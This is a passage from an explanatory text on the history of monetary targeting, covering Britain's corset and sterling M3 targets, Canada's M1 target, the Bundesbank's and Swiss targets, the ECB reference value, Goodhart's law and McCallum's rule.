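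Benjamin Friedman and Kenneth Kuttner had tested a version of this idea. If the Fed was varying money to offset disturbances to spending, those disturbances should have explained a growing share of the movements in M1. The share peaked at 17% in 1980, when M1 still predicted prices, and fell almost to zero after the mid-1980s. Their result depends on the assumptions they used to separate the disturbances, and covers only the first part of the period that Milton Friedman had in mind. Even if his explanation was right, it supports only his claim that money matters. A thermostat works by varying the fuel, while his rule would have kept money growth constant.

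Friedman came close to conceding this. In June 2003 he told the *Financial Times*, "The use of quantity of money as a target has not been a success" (quoted in Mises Wire's *Friedman changes his mind*). He added that he was not sure he would still push it as hard as he once had. In the thermostat article two months later, he still explained inflation with MV = PY.

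## Money targets in Britain and Canada

Friedman and Kuttner considered two causes for the breakdown of the link between money and spending in the United States, financial change and the Fed's own use of its targets. These causes are easier to tell apart in Britain and Canada. The Bank of England penalised banks whose deposits grew too fast, and published figures show how the banks responded. The Bank of Canada had no such penalty and steered money only through interest rates, yet the link between money and spending changed there too.

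### The British target of 1976

The pound lost about a quarter of its value in 1976, and investors became reluctant to hold British government debt. In July Denis Healey, the Labour government's finance minister, announced that M3 should grow by about 12% in the financial year. M3 was the notes and coin held by the public plus the bank deposits of UK residents. In December, as Britain negotiated a loan from the International Monetary Fund, he gave a range of 9–13% for growth in sterling M3, which excluded deposits in foreign currencies.

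Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, describes the arguments behind these targets from inside the Bank of England, which he joined as a junior economist in 1978. He writes that no permanent official at the Bank or the Treasury wanted a rule like Friedman's. Healey himself recalled that he published the targets largely to placate the financial markets. The Bank's economists had no equation that predicted M3, and two of them told their colleagues so in 1977. Officials relied instead on an accounting identity:

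growth of sterling M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold outside the banks + new bank lending + net flows from abroad

If the government borrows £10 billion, sells £7 billion of bonds to the public, and banks lend £4 billion more, sterling M3 rises by £7 billion, provided that nothing flows in from abroad. Officials could therefore slow money growth by cutting government borrowing, having the Bank sell more bonds, or raising interest rates to discourage lending. Cutting borrowing mattered most politically. Hotson calls the whole arrangement a "conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies".

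Gordon Richardson, the Bank's governor, pressed Healey to adopt a target. Sir Douglas Wass, the Treasury's most senior official, worried that a target would override every other aim. Richardson saw targets as checkpoints and rejected any permanent formula. Charles Goodhart, his adviser on monetary policy, argued that politicians almost always wanted to put off raising interest rates, and that a published target would make delay harder.

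The target did sometimes change policy. In 1977 foreign money poured into Britain, and the Bank sold pounds to hold down the exchange rate, which added to sterling M3. Wass was willing to let the money supply grow, but Healey chose to cut back the intervention, let the pound rise and keep the target.

### The corset

The Bank also had a direct control on deposits, which predated the targets. It had abolished ceilings on bank lending in 1971, and banks began bidding for large deposits to meet any demand for loans. During 1973 bank lending to the private sector grew by 33% and M3 by 28%, while M1 grew by little more than 5%. Higher interest rates were slow to help. Rates on large deposits rose faster than rates on overdrafts, so companies could sometimes borrow on overdraft and redeposit the money at a profit, which inflated M3 further.

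In December 1973 the Bank of England responded with the supplementary special deposits scheme, known in the City of London as the corset. The Bank's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, explains how it worked. Each bank's interest-bearing deposits could grow at a set rate from a base period. A bank that exceeded that path had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, where it earned no interest. From November 1974 the required share was 5% of the first 3% above the path, 25% of the next 2%, and 50% of anything beyond.

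A bank with a permitted level of £1,000 million and actual deposits of £1,060 million had to hand over 5% of £30 million, 25% of £20 million and 50% of £10 million, a total of £11.5 million. In the top band, a bank that raised another £100 could lend only £50 of it but paid interest on all £100, which doubled the interest cost of each pound it lent.

The Bank applied the corset in three periods: from December 1973 to February 1975, for about nine months from November 1976, and for the two years to June 1980. Banks paid few penalties until late 1979, partly because they found ways to avoid them. The best-documented method was the bank bill. A company that wanted to borrow issued a bill, which is a promise to pay a fixed sum in a few months, and its bank guaranteed the bill for a fee. An investor who might otherwise have made a large deposit bought the bill, which was as safe and easy to sell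 as a certificate of deposit. The bank recorded neither a loan nor a deposit, so the transaction appeared in neither the corset's total nor sterling M3.

Bills held outside the banks rose from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. Banks also shifted lending to the discount houses, specialist dealers in short-term debt that the scheme did not cover, and small exempt banks grew unusually fast. In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, which had stopped most British residents from banking abroad, so anyone could now hold sterling deposits in another country, where the scheme did not apply. The governor asked British banks not to use this route, but he had no such influence over foreign banks.

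Some banks also expected the control to return in 1978 and built up deposits early, because a higher base would raise the limit on their later deposits. Between July 1977 and June 1978, interest-bearing deposits covered by the scheme grew by 21%, while sterling M3 grew by 14%. The Bank therefore set the new base as the average for the six months to April 1978, which ended before it announced the scheme in June. An AI developer that expected a cap on the yearly growth of compute would have a similar reason to train a very large model before the cap began.

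The Bank could have counted the bills, as financial analysts were already doing when they adjusted sterling M3, but it doubted that this would have solved the problem. Large companies could have issued bills without a bank's guarantee, or lent directly to one another, and both would have been harder to measure. In its review, the Bank concluded that whatever the definition of money, people could probably develop close substitutes if officials restricted it directly. It still thought the corset had a real effect for a while, because new channels take time to build.

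When the corset ended in June 1980, much of the business it had hidden returned to the banks' books. In the month to mid-July, bills held outside the banks fell by £1,000 million and private deposits rose by £3,000 million. Sterling M3 grew by more than 5% in that month and by more than 7% in three months. The Bank had expected a smaller rise, and could not tell how much of the growth was new money and how much had only become visible. If it held to its target, it might tighten policy by accident. Adjusting the target would have required guessing how much business had returned, and officials made no explicit adjustment.

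### The Medium-Term Financial Strategy

The jump came four months after Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government committed itself to sterling M3 more firmly than Labour ever had. In March 1980 its finance minister, Sir Geoffrey Howe, announced the Medium-Term Financial Strategy, a four-year plan for money growth, public spending and taxes. Sterling M3 was to grow by 7–11% a year in the period to April 1981 (Hansard 1980). Howe planned to reduce the rate to about 6% by 1983–84, half the rate in the year before his announcement.

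The new target was much harsher than Healey's. In July 1976 the target was 12% and prices had risen by 13% over the previous year, but in early 1980 prices were rising by almost 20% a year. The plan also drew wider attention to the monthly figures. Hotson recalls that, until then, a small group of specialists had followed them and listened to the Bank's explanations of distortions. Afterwards, journalists of all kinds reported each overshoot as a political failure, and traders tried to guess how the government would react.

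Sterling M3 grew at an annual rate of about 19% over the target period, against a ceiling of 11%. Most other evidence suggested that policy was very tight. The Bank's main interest rate had stood at 17% since November 1979, and the pound had risen so far that, on Hotson's figures, British competitiveness worsened by 40%. Inflation peaked at 22% in May 1980 and fell to 13% by January 1981, during a deep recession. Richardson compared sterling M3 to a garden thermometer that shows a warm day when there is frost on the grass, which leads its owner to conclude that it is broken. The Bank cut its rate to 16% in July 1980 and 14% in November, although sterling M3 was still far above its target.

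The end of the corset explains only part of the overshoot. Bills outside the banks fell by about £2.2 billion, or nearly 4% of sterling M3, which was then around £60 billion. That is less than half of the eight points by which growth exceeded the ceiling. Some business may have returned through channels that nobody measured, but the Bank found little sign of deposits coming back from abroad. Government borrowing was £5 billion higher than planned, according to the Bank of England's *Economic commentary*, and it added to money unless the Bank sold enough extra bonds to match. Companies also borrowed during the recession to pay interest and finance unsold goods. High interest rates, the government's main tool for controlling money growth, may therefore have increased borrowing, and so money growth, at first.

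In his March 1981 budget Howe set a target range of 6–10% for growth in sterling M3 over the next period. Hansard (1981) shows that he measured this growth from the actual February level, including the whole overshoot. He thought special factors had caused the rapid growth and should not add to future inflation, though he admitted he could not be certain they were the only causes.

### What base drift costs

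The Fed had allowed base drift every quarter in the late 1970s, but in Britain it added a whole year's overshoot to the base at once. Suppose money starts at 100 and the growth targets are 9% in the first year and 8% in the second, the midpoints of Howe's two ranges. Money actually grows by 19% in the first year.

| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| On target from the original base | 109 | 117.7 |
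| Overshoot, then on target from the new base | 119 | 128.5 |

In the second year the central bank meets its target exactly, but money still ends 9% above the original path. If the bank keeps meeting its targets, money stays 9% higher for good. With velocity unchanged, spending also stays 9% higher, and eventually so do prices. To return to the original path in the second year, the bank would have to shrink money from 119 to 117.7, or about 1%. With prices still rising by more than 10% a year, that would mean a severe squeeze.

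Whether the central bank should reverse an overshoot of its money target depends on the cause. When investors replace bills held outside the banks with deposits, measured money grows but nobody has more to spend, so reversing the increase would tighten policy needlessly. But if banks created the money by lending for new spending, accepting the overshoot allows the resulting inflation. In 1981 sterling M3 had probably grown for both reasons, and nobody knew how much each had contributed.

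Treasury officials had wanted more of this flexibility. In 1977 a committee under Michael Bridgeman worked on a rolling target that would start from a new base every six months. Richardson and Goodhart argued that a yearly target was stricter. The Bank won the argument, but the government still reset the base three times between October 1978 and February 1980.

### How the target ended

The 1980 plan had implied a range of 5–9% for 1982–83. In March 1982 Howe raised it to 8–12% and applied it to three aggregates, including M1 and a broader total that counted building society deposits. Sir Ian Gilmour, a Conservative critic, called monetary policy "the uncontrollable in pursuit of the indefinable". Hotson dates the end of strict targeting to 1981, when Howe added other indicators such as the exchange rate, and reckons that the strict regime had lasted less than a year.

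The Bank then restrained sterling M3 by selling more government bonds than the government needed to finance its borrowing, a practice called overfunding. Buyers paid for the bonds from their bank deposits, which reduced sterling M3 but did little to slow bank lending. Nigel Lawson, who succeeded Howe in 1983, announced an end to overfunding in 1985. Sterling M3 soon rose above its target range, and he suspended the target in October. He set a new range of 11–15% for 1986–87, but banks were expanding their mortgage lending and sterling M3 exceeded that range too. The March 1987 budget set no target for broad money. Inflation had fallen below 5% by 1983.

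### Goodhart's law and its neighbours

Goodhart had described the problem before Britain published its first target. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that any regularity economists find in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in the Bank of England's *Workshop on Analysing the Information Content of Money* (2026). His example was the 1971 reform that freed banks to compete for deposits. The Bank's economists had estimated demand for M3 using data from years when ceilings limited bank lending, and their equations failed after the reform.

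People now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any target that goes wrong, which hides differences between the causes. In its narrow sense, the law concerns pressure on the measured quantity itself. Britain's corset made certain deposits expensive for banks, so banks and their customers replaced them with bills that served the same purpose. Sterling M3 then grew more slowly, with little change in how much people could borrow and spend.

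The Lucas critique, published by the Chicago economist Robert Lucas in 1976, holds that people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so an equation estimated under one policy may fail under another. This can happen without any pressure on a measure or any evasion. Suppose people hold thirteen weeks' income as money when inflation is 15%. If the government convinces them that inflation will fall to 3%, they may decide to hold sixteen weeks' income, because money will lose its value more slowly. The velocity of money then falls, because the old ratio depended on the old policy. An economist who understood how people choose their money holdings could, in principle, have predicted the new ratio, but it is much harder to predict which substitute bankers will invent.

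Plain structural change occurs when the link between money growth and inflation shifts for reasons unrelated to the target. Broadbent (2023), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank published in *Monetary policy*, gives the standard British example. After the financial liberalisation of the early 1980s, banks began to pay interest on ordinary accounts. People moved savings into them with no plan to spend more, and broad money kept growing fast while inflation fell sharply.

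The British data separate the first and last of these causes fairly well. Bills held outside the banks rose each time the Bank applied the corset, from £350 million to £500 million in the first period and from £320 million to £430 million in the second. They fell after the second period and fell much further after the third. A general trend in finance would not have followed the Bank's timetable. Broadbent's strongest evidence for structural change comes from 1992 to 2007, when Britain had no money target, yet broad money grew much faster than would be expected with inflation of about 2%.

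The evidence for the Lucas critique is weaker. In January 1981 Lawson, then a junior minister, argued that broad money grows too fast while high interest rates squeeze out inflation, but would settle later. People adapting to a new policy would produce that pattern. But sterling M3 did not settle during his first years as Chancellor, which suggests that interest-bearing accounts and freer lending mattered more than this adjustment.

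| Cause | What people do | British evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Replace the controlled deposits with something uncounted | Bank bills rose and fell with the corset |
| Lucas critique | Adjust to the inflation they now expect | Possible during 1980–83, but hard to isolate |
| Structural change | Use new kinds of account, whatever the target | Fast growth of broad money with no target in force |

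Officials also respond to targets. In a later reflection, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart observes that authorities often want to show that they have met their targets, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation of the figures by those they regulate. Overfunding is an example of officials changing their own conduct. In his first budget, in 1984, Lawson also dropped two aggregates that were overshooting and adopted a target for the monetary base.

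### Canada's success with M1

The Bank of Canada chose a narrower measure, M1, because the public's demand for it seemed predictable. Hotson heard Canadian and Swiss officials make this argument at international meetings and was persuaded, since the Bank of England's own research at the time also suggested that demand for M1 was predictable. Goodhart reminded him that the Treasury had banned any discussion of an M1 target. Bridgeman had objected that such a target would give the Bank of England more influence over interest rates.

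Governor Gerald Bouey announced the first Canadian target range for M1 growth, 10–15%, in November 1975, when consumer prices were rising by about 10% a year. He lowered it in steps to 4–8% by early 1981. The Bank of Canada used an equation to estimate how much M1 people would want to hold, given their income and short-term interest rates. It then set interest rates at the level where that amount would match the target. M1 growth stayed within the ranges or below them for most of the period, yet inflation was about 9% in 1979 and above 12% in 1981.

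As in the United States, companies had learned to keep less in their checking accounts by using new bank services. From about 1980 households could move money into savings accounts that paid interest daily and did not count as M1. Companies and households therefore held less M1 at any given income and interest rate. Suppose the equation predicted M1 growth of 8% at an interest rate of 10%, but the new services cut this to 4%. A central bank with a target of 4–8% would see no reason to raise rates, even if spending was growing too fast. In 1981 M1 grew by about 4% and nominal GDP by about 15%, so velocity rose by roughly 11%. The Bank of Canada could meet its target because the relationship of M1 to income and interest rates had changed.

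The target put no direct pressure on Canadian banks, so the narrow form of Goodhart's law explains little here. The change was largely structural, although inflation encouraged it by raising the interest people lost by holding idle balances. The British record gives little reason to think that a broader aggregate would have been a safe guide, although monetarists could reply that the Bank of Canada had picked the wrong one, since broader measures grew faster than M1. Britain's M1 equations also failed once banks paid interest on current accounts, and by 1982 the Bank of England's economist John Trundle judged them "useless for policy".

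The Bank of Canada dropped its money target in November 1982. Bouey said the following year that the Bank had not abandoned the aggregates but that they had "abandoned us".

### Why meeting a target can mislead

Canada met its targets while inflation stayed high, and Britain missed its targets while inflation fell. If officials can meet a target whether or not policy is working, meeting it is weak evidence that policy is working. Suppose a central bank has a 90% chance of meeting its money target if policy is tight enough and an 80% chance if policy is too loose. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that policy is tight enough should raise it only to 53% if the bank meets the target, and lower it to 33% if the bank overshoots.

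People also look for a cause when a target is missed. The British overshoot of 1980 was so large that officials had to compare sterling M3 with the exchange rate, output and prices, and they concluded that the measure was at fault. Canadian officials had no such miss in M1 to prompt them, so they had to notice from inflation that something was wrong, and inflation responds to policy only after a long delay.

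Direct controls make the problem worse because they change the number that officials use as evidence. In 1979 the corset slowed the growth of sterling M3 by an amount that nobody knew at the time, so officials could learn very little from good figures unless they also checked bills, discount houses and banks abroad.

### Money after the pandemic

In 2020 and 2021 the Bank of England bought £440 billion of government bonds, and broad money rose far above its earlier trend. Inflation then climbed to 11% in October 2022. To economists who still tracked money, the old link between money growth and inflation seemed to have held after all. In March 2026 the Bank held a workshop to review the evidence, where its staff measured money as an overhang, the difference between what people hold and what they would normally want to hold. If households want deposits worth ten months of spending and have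 twelve, the overhang is 20%. They can remove it by spending more, repaying bank loans, or deciding that they want larger balances.

Money and nominal GDP have been more closely linked over the long run than the 1980s alone suggest. For Britain since the late eighteenth century, the staff found a correlation of 0.86 between the two in cycles lasting 32 to 64 years. For business cycles of four to eight years, it was only 0.35. Interest rate decisions depend on the shorter horizon, as did the yearly targets.

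Even for the pandemic, the evidence that money growth drives inflation is mixed. At the end of 2021 households held nearly 20% more money than two years earlier but were spending no more in cash terms than before the pandemic. Prices had risen because goods were scarce. Spending then grew quickly in 2022 and 2023 and caught up with the growth in money, as a monetary explanation would predict. Broadbent doubts that money alone can explain the episode, because a simple money-based model had predicted more consumer spending than occurred. He adds that purely monetary inflation would have raised all prices alike, whereas food and energy prices jumped.

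Clements-Partridge and Thomas, two of the Bank's economists, accept in *Money talks, broadly speaking* that broad money failed as an intermediate target in the 1980s. They think supply disruptions started the inflation of 2021, and that higher energy prices probably made households run down their extra deposits faster. They propose using money as a cross-check on other indicators. Under their proposal, the Bank's policymakers would have to explain where a large overhang of money came from and what risk it posed, even if they concluded that the risk was small. Goodhart made the same case at the workshop. Since 2024 the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* has regularly compared money with its trend. The size of any overhang still depends on an estimate of how much money people want to hold, which British economists could not establish in 1977.

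## Money targets in Germany and Switzerland, and the rules that replaced them

Germany kept money targets for 24 years, until the euro replaced the mark at the start of 1999. Switzerland kept them until the end of 1999, apart from one short break. Both countries had lower inflation than other rich countries. Between 1974 and 1982, consumer prices rose by 46% in Germany and almost doubled in the United States. These records are the best evidence that a money target can last, although both central banks applied their targets much more loosely than Friedman would have allowed.

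### Why the German targets lasted

Before March 1973 the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, could not control money growth because Germany had fixed the mark against the dollar. When foreigners wanted more marks at that rate, the Bundesbank had to create them and buy dollars. German inflation averaged 2.4% in the 1960s, slightly more than America's 2.3%, according to *Opting Out of the Great Inflation* (Beyer, Gaspar and colleagues, 2013). Germany already had an independent central bank, and many Germans had lost their savings in the hyperinflation of 1923 and again in the currency reform of 1948, but inflation was not unusually low until the mark floated and the Bundesbank could set its own policy.

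Public opinion protected the Bundesbank's independence. In May 1956 its predecessor raised its main interest rate from 4.5% to 5.5%, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer complained in public that the guillotine would fall on ordinary citizens. The press and the public sided with the central bank, and the Bundesbank Act of 1957 freed the Bundesbank from government instructions. In Britain, ministers controlled both interest rates and the money targets.

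German savers also had less reason to shift their money between accounts. Germany had removed its controls on deposit interest rates in 1967 and did not allow money market funds until 1994, so it had no sudden change like the American one of 1981. An earlier study by Andreas Beyer found that demand for M3, the Bundesbank's broad measure of money, was stable from 1975 to 1994. If people held more M3 than their incomes and interest rates would suggest, the excess eventually disappeared. But these departures were large, and changes in them varied more than M3 growth itself, so a single year's figure could mislead the Bundesbank even though demand was stable over the longer run.

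### How the Bundesbank set a target

The Bundesbank announced its first target in December 1974, for growth of 8% over the following year. Until 1987 the target applied to what it called the central bank money stock, which was currency plus a fraction of bank deposits, and from 1988 it applied to M3. The Bundesbank used the growth-rate form of the equation of exchange:

target money growth = tolerated inflation + growth of potential output − trend growth of velocity

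Potential output is what the economy can produce at normal use of its workers and machines. For 1994 the Bundesbank tolerated inflation of 2%, expected potential output to grow by 2.5%, and expected velocity to fall by 1%. These figures implied money growth of 2 + 2.5 − (−1) = 5.5%, and the Bundesbank announced a target range of 4–6%. M3 grew by 5.7% that year.

This is Friedman's formula, but the Bundesbank put new numbers into it every year and published most of them. In 1976 it allowed for inflation of 4–5%, which it called "unavoidable", and by 1985 it had cut this to 2%. Its allowance for velocity changed sign. The table gives the percentages for six years, from figures that Beyer and colleagues collected. A positive number in the velocity column means the Bundesbank expected velocity to fall and added to the target.

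| Year | Tolerated inflation | Potential output growth | Velocity allowance | Implied money growth | Target range | Actual money growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 5–8 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 1990 | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 5 | 4–6 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 1993 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 6 | 4.5–6.5 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 1994 | 2 | 2.5 | +1 | 5.5 | 4–6 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 1995 | 2 | 2.75 | +1 | 5.75 | 4–6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
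| 1996 | 2 | 2.5 | +1 | 5.5 | 4–7 | 8.1 | 1.4 |

If the Bundesbank had written its 1980 allowance for velocity into a permanent rule, money growth in 1994 would have been two percentage points too low by the bank's later estimate. Part of that difference exists because in 1988 the Bundesbank changed the monetary aggregate it targeted, and a permanent rule would also have had to allow for that change.

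### The misses and the explanations

The Bundesbank missed its target in 11 of the 24 years, including each of the first four, according to Beyer and colleagues. Their count is generous to the Bundesbank because it treats 1981 as a success, although money grew by 3.5% over the year against a range of 4–7%. It also treats 1991 as a success, although growth of 5.2% met only the original range and not the lower one of 3–5% that the Bundesbank set at midyear.

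Otmar Issing, who co-wrote the study and was the Bundesbank's chief economist from 1990 to 1998, says most misses were deliberate. The Bundesbank had told the public from the start that it could not promise precision, and it explained each miss in terms of its consequences for inflation. In the late 1970s it allowed rapid money growth because it expected the strong mark to slow the economy and hold down prices, and it thought the 1975 recession was deeper than later figures showed. It overshot again from 1986 to 1988, when oil was cheap, the mark was strong and inflation averaged less than 1%. In 1992 M3 grew by 9.4%, well above the range of 3.5–5.5%. Germany had reunified two years earlier and was borrowing heavily to rebuild the east, and high short-term interest rates were drawing savings out of bonds and into time deposits, which M3 counted.

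Inflation averaged 2.6% in the years when the Bundesbank missed its money target and 3.4% in the years when it met it. This supports the Bundesbank's claim that a miss did not mean failure, but money affects prices with a delay, so same-year figures are weak evidence. A monetarist can point out that inflation rose from −0.2% in 1986 to 2.8% in 1989, after three years of overshooting. The overshoots of 1992 and 1993 fit that account less well, because inflation fell to 1.8% by 1995.

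Monetarists soon stopped regarding the Bundesbank as monetarist. Karl Brunner, a leading monetarist who had discussed the new strategy with its officials, attacked the way they carried it out. The Bundesbank influenced money through interest rates and refused to control the monetary base directly. It also started each year's target from the level the money stock had actually reached, which allowed base drift.

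### Did the Bundesbank target money or inflation?

Ben Bernanke, then an economist at Princeton and later chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted that money targets guided German policy. His article *Inflation targeting* describes a test. If money grows faster than its target but other factors keep the Bundesbank's inflation forecast unchanged, a central bank targeting money would raise interest rates, while one targeting inflation would not. Bernanke and Mihov (1996), in *What Does the Bundesbank Target?*, found that German policy responded very little to forecasts of money growth when they held the inflation forecast constant, and concluded that the Bundesbank was really targeting inflation.

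Events in 1994 fit their view. M3 grew far faster than its target range in the first months of the year, and the Bundesbank cut its discount rate three times between February and May. M3 growth then slowed and was back within the range by the fourth quarter, so 1994 counts as a success.

Beyer and colleagues defend the targets with a different argument. The amount of money people want to hold rises with prices and output and falls as interest rates rise. If a central bank sets interest rates so that money grows exactly at its target, its behaviour follows the equation

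change in interest rate = (1/h) × [(inflation − tolerated inflation) + e × (output growth − potential output growth)]

Here e measures how strongly money demand responds to output, and h how strongly it responds to interest rates. The equation leaves out shifts in money demand. Under this equation, a strict money targeter raises interest rates when output is growing too fast, whether output is above or below its potential. Most estimates of central bank behaviour assume instead that the bank responds to the output gap, the difference between output and its potential.

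Their estimates use the figures available to the Bundesbank at the time. Between 1965 and 1974, when expected inflation rose by one percentage point, the Bundesbank raised its interest rate by about 0.7 of a point in the long run, so the real interest rate, after inflation, fell. Between 1975 and 1998 it raised the rate by 1.7 points. Its response to the output gap dropped from 0.5 to almost zero, and it began to respond clearly to growth in the gap. This may have helped Germany avoid the mistake of other central banks in the 1970s, which overestimated how far output was below its potential and kept interest rates too low.

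This pattern does not prove that the Bundesbank followed its money targets, because the same study finds it in American data for 1983 to 1998, when the Federal Reserve had largely stopped using money targets to set interest rates. The study's estimate of how the Bundesbank responded to unexpected shifts in money demand is better evidence. It implies that the bank recognised about 77% of these shifts as they happened and ignored them, but responded to the other 23% by raising interest rates when money grew too fast. If this estimate is right, the targets had some effect on policy, but the estimate relies on a single equation for money demand to identify the shifts.

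The targets also informed people outside the Bundesbank. During the oil shock of 1974, unions and employers ignored the bank's warnings and agreed large wage increases, and both unemployment and inflation rose. A published target showed them in advance how much spending the Bundesbank intended to allow, so they could expect higher wages to lead to job losses. Laubach and Posen conclude in *Disciplined Discretion* that neither Germany nor Switzerland was a strict money targeter, and that their announced targets served to commit officials to explaining themselves. A central bank that has to justify each overshoot in public finds it harder to let inflation rise unnoticed.

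Economists have modelled this as a central bank that wants to minimise

(inflation − tolerated inflation)² + a × (output gap)² + b × (interest rate − normal rate)² + c × (money growth − target)²

where a, b and c are the weights it gives to each miss. Without the last term, a bank that decides afresh each quarter has little reason to keep interest rates high after a burst of inflation has passed. With it, the bank keeps them high for longer, and companies that expect this raise their prices less in the first place. In simulations by the economist Ulf Söderström, a money target closed about 80% of the gap between this kind of case-by-case policy and the best policy a bank could commit itself to. The result is striking because money has no influence on inflation in his model and does not help to predict it. A target for some other variable that moves with inflation and output might work as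 well.

The German targets gave an independent central bank a public standard for explaining its decisions, and they may have made it more consistent. The evidence supports this better than it supports the stronger claim that the targets controlled inflation by controlling money. Britain also published targets, but its central bank was not independent and its inflation record was much worse. Nobody can say how an independent Bundesbank would have done after 1973 with a published inflation norm and no money target.

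### Switzerland's five-year path

The Swiss National Bank also set its first yearly target, for M1, in 1975. It suspended the target in October 1978 because investors' purchases had pushed the franc too high for exporters to compete, and it promised to hold the franc down against the mark. M1 grew by about 16% that year, and inflation rose from about 1% in 1978 to 6.5% in 1981. From 1980 the bank set yearly targets for the monetary base, which it controlled much more directly.

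In 1987 Swiss banks began to settle payments with each other through a new electronic system, and in January 1988 the authorities relaxed the rules on how much cash banks had to hold. Banks suddenly needed far fewer reserves. The target for 1988 was 3% growth in the monetary base. The base shrank by about 4%, but policy was still too loose because demand for reserves had fallen even further. Inflation passed 5% in 1990. Banks were not trying to evade the target. The central bank had helped to introduce the payment system but still misjudged how much demand for reserves would fall.

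At the end of 1990 the bank replaced yearly targets with a path for the base to grow by an average of 1% a year over three to five years. It adopted a second path at the same rate for 1995 to 1999. A multi-year path lets a central bank respond to a crisis without abandoning its rule, but requires it to make up for an overshoot later. Suppose the base starts at 100 and jumps to 104 in the first year of a five-year path that ends at 105.1. It can then grow by an average of only about 0.26% a year over the remaining four years. With yearly targets of 1%, each measured from the level actually reached, the base would end at 108.2.

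In the late 1990s the Swiss National Bank let the monetary base rise above its target path because the economy was stagnating, inflation had fallen to zero, and low interest rates had led the public to want more banknotes. In December 1999 it gave up money targets. It announced that it would aim to keep inflation below 2%, set interest rates using a forecast of inflation over the next three years, and still use money as one source of information.

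### The European reference value

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over German monetary policy in 1999, with Issing as its first chief economist. It brought the Bundesbank's formula with it but called the result a reference value, to make clear that it would not try to correct every departure. Bofinger (2021), in *European Macroeconomics*, reproduces the sum, which took inflation as 1.5%, growth in potential output as 2.25% and the yearly fall in velocity as 0.75%:

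1.5 + 2.25 − (−0.75) = 4.5% growth in M3

In 2001 the ECB found that M3 counted some securities held by foreigners as money, and removed them, which lowered measured growth. As share prices fell, investors moved money from shares into deposits and money market funds, which raised M3 growth. By early 2003 M3 was growing by about 8% a year, while inflation was close to 2%. In May the ECB demoted its monetary analysis to a cross-check on its forecasts and stopped reviewing the reference value each year.

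M3 grew by about 7% a year on average between 1999 and 2007, and nominal GDP by about 4%. Velocity therefore fell by about 3% a year, four times as fast as the formula had allowed. Some economists, including the German group Kronberger Kreis in *ECB Monetary Policy Strategy* (2024), still want the ECB to pay more attention to such benchmarks. The ECB was satisfied with its 2% inflation target and did not reconsider it in its latest strategy review, as the Bundesbank's *Key results of the 2024/2025 monetary policy strategy review* (2025) explains.

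Because the relationship between money and spending kept changing, central banks and economists tried switching to a different monetary aggregate, adjusting the aggregate's growth rate for recent changes in velocity, or dropping money targets and using forecasts to target inflation.

### Changing the aggregate

In 1988 the Bundesbank switched its target from the central bank money stock to M3, which counted a mark in cash and a mark in the bank equally. The central bank money stock had weighted deposits by the reserve ratios of January 1974, so 100 marks in cash counted as 100, 100 marks in a checking account as 16.6, and 100 marks in a savings account as 8.1. An extra billion marks held in cash therefore raised the total about six times as much as an extra billion in checking accounts. When low interest rates led people to hold more cash in the mid-1980s, the measure exaggerated the growth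 of money.

M3 grew by 6.7% in its first year as the new target aggregate, above the 6% ceiling, then came close to its target in the next two years. Similar changes went worse in the United States and Britain.

This repair works only if the new measure includes the substitutes people will use next as well as those they have already adopted. Statisticians can reconstruct the history of a new aggregate, so officials can always find one that would have tracked spending well. Because they chose it for that fit, the fit is weak evidence that it will track spending in future. Officials also need independent evidence that the old measure has failed, or they will be tempted to change it whenever they miss a target.

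### McCallum's rule

Bennett McCallum, an American economist, proposed a rule in 1988 that corrects itself. He applied it to the monetary base and aimed it at total spending. In each quarter,

Δb = Δx* − v̄ + λ × (x* − x)

The terms are as follows.

- Δb is the growth of the monetary base in the coming quarter.
- Δx* is the chosen growth of nominal GDP per quarter. McCallum used a rate equal to 3% a year, which he expected to give stable prices.
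- v̄ is the average quarterly growth of base velocity, nominal GDP divided by the base, over the previous 16 quarters.
- x* − x is the percentage by which nominal GDP in the last quarter fell short of its target path.
- λ is the share of that shortfall that the central bank tries to correct each quarter. McCallum used 0.25.

Suppose the target is for spending to grow 5% a year, or 1.25% a quarter. Velocity has been growing by 0.5% a quarter, and spending is 2% below its target path. The monetary base should grow by 1.25 − 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25% this quarter. If spending were on its path, the base would grow by only 0.75%.

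The velocity term adjusts for lasting changes in velocity, but slowly. The last term corrects for past misses, because the target path for spending does not move when the bank misses it. Suppose velocity growth changes from 3% a year to −2% and stays there, roughly what happened to American M1 in the early 1980s. Under a fixed money-growth rule designed for the old trend and a 5% spending target, spending would stop growing and would be 18% below its path after four years. Under McCallum's rule, spending would fall at most about 3% below its path, after about a year and a half, and then recover. This assumes that the monetary base affects spending within the quarter. With longer delays the shortfall would be larger, and a high value of λ could make spending swing above and below its path, since the bank would keep adding money while earlier additions were still taking effect.

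McCallum simulated his rule on American data for 1954 to 1985 and found that nominal GNP would typically have stayed within about 2% of its target path. The result has the same weakness as the simulations of Friedman's rule, and no major central bank adopted his rule.

The rule works only if quarterly spending figures are reliable and the velocity trend changes slowly relative to the 16-quarter average. The Swiss payment system changed demand for the base within months, and a year later a four-year average would have included only a quarter of the change. The rule also depends on banks using extra reserves. After the 2008 financial crisis, the American monetary base grew from less than $1 trillion to about $4 trillion by 2014. Banks held most of the extra reserves, on which the Federal Reserve now paid interest, and spending grew only slowly. A central bank following the rule would have had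 to keep enlarging the base until the average reflected the fall in velocity.

### Aiming at inflation itself

New Zealand, Canada and Britain stopped using money growth as an intermediate target. Mervyn King, who was the Bank of England's chief economist when Britain adopted its inflation target, gives two reasons from the 1980s in *Inflation Targets* (2024). The relation between money and inflation had proved unstable, and money targets were hard to explain to the public.

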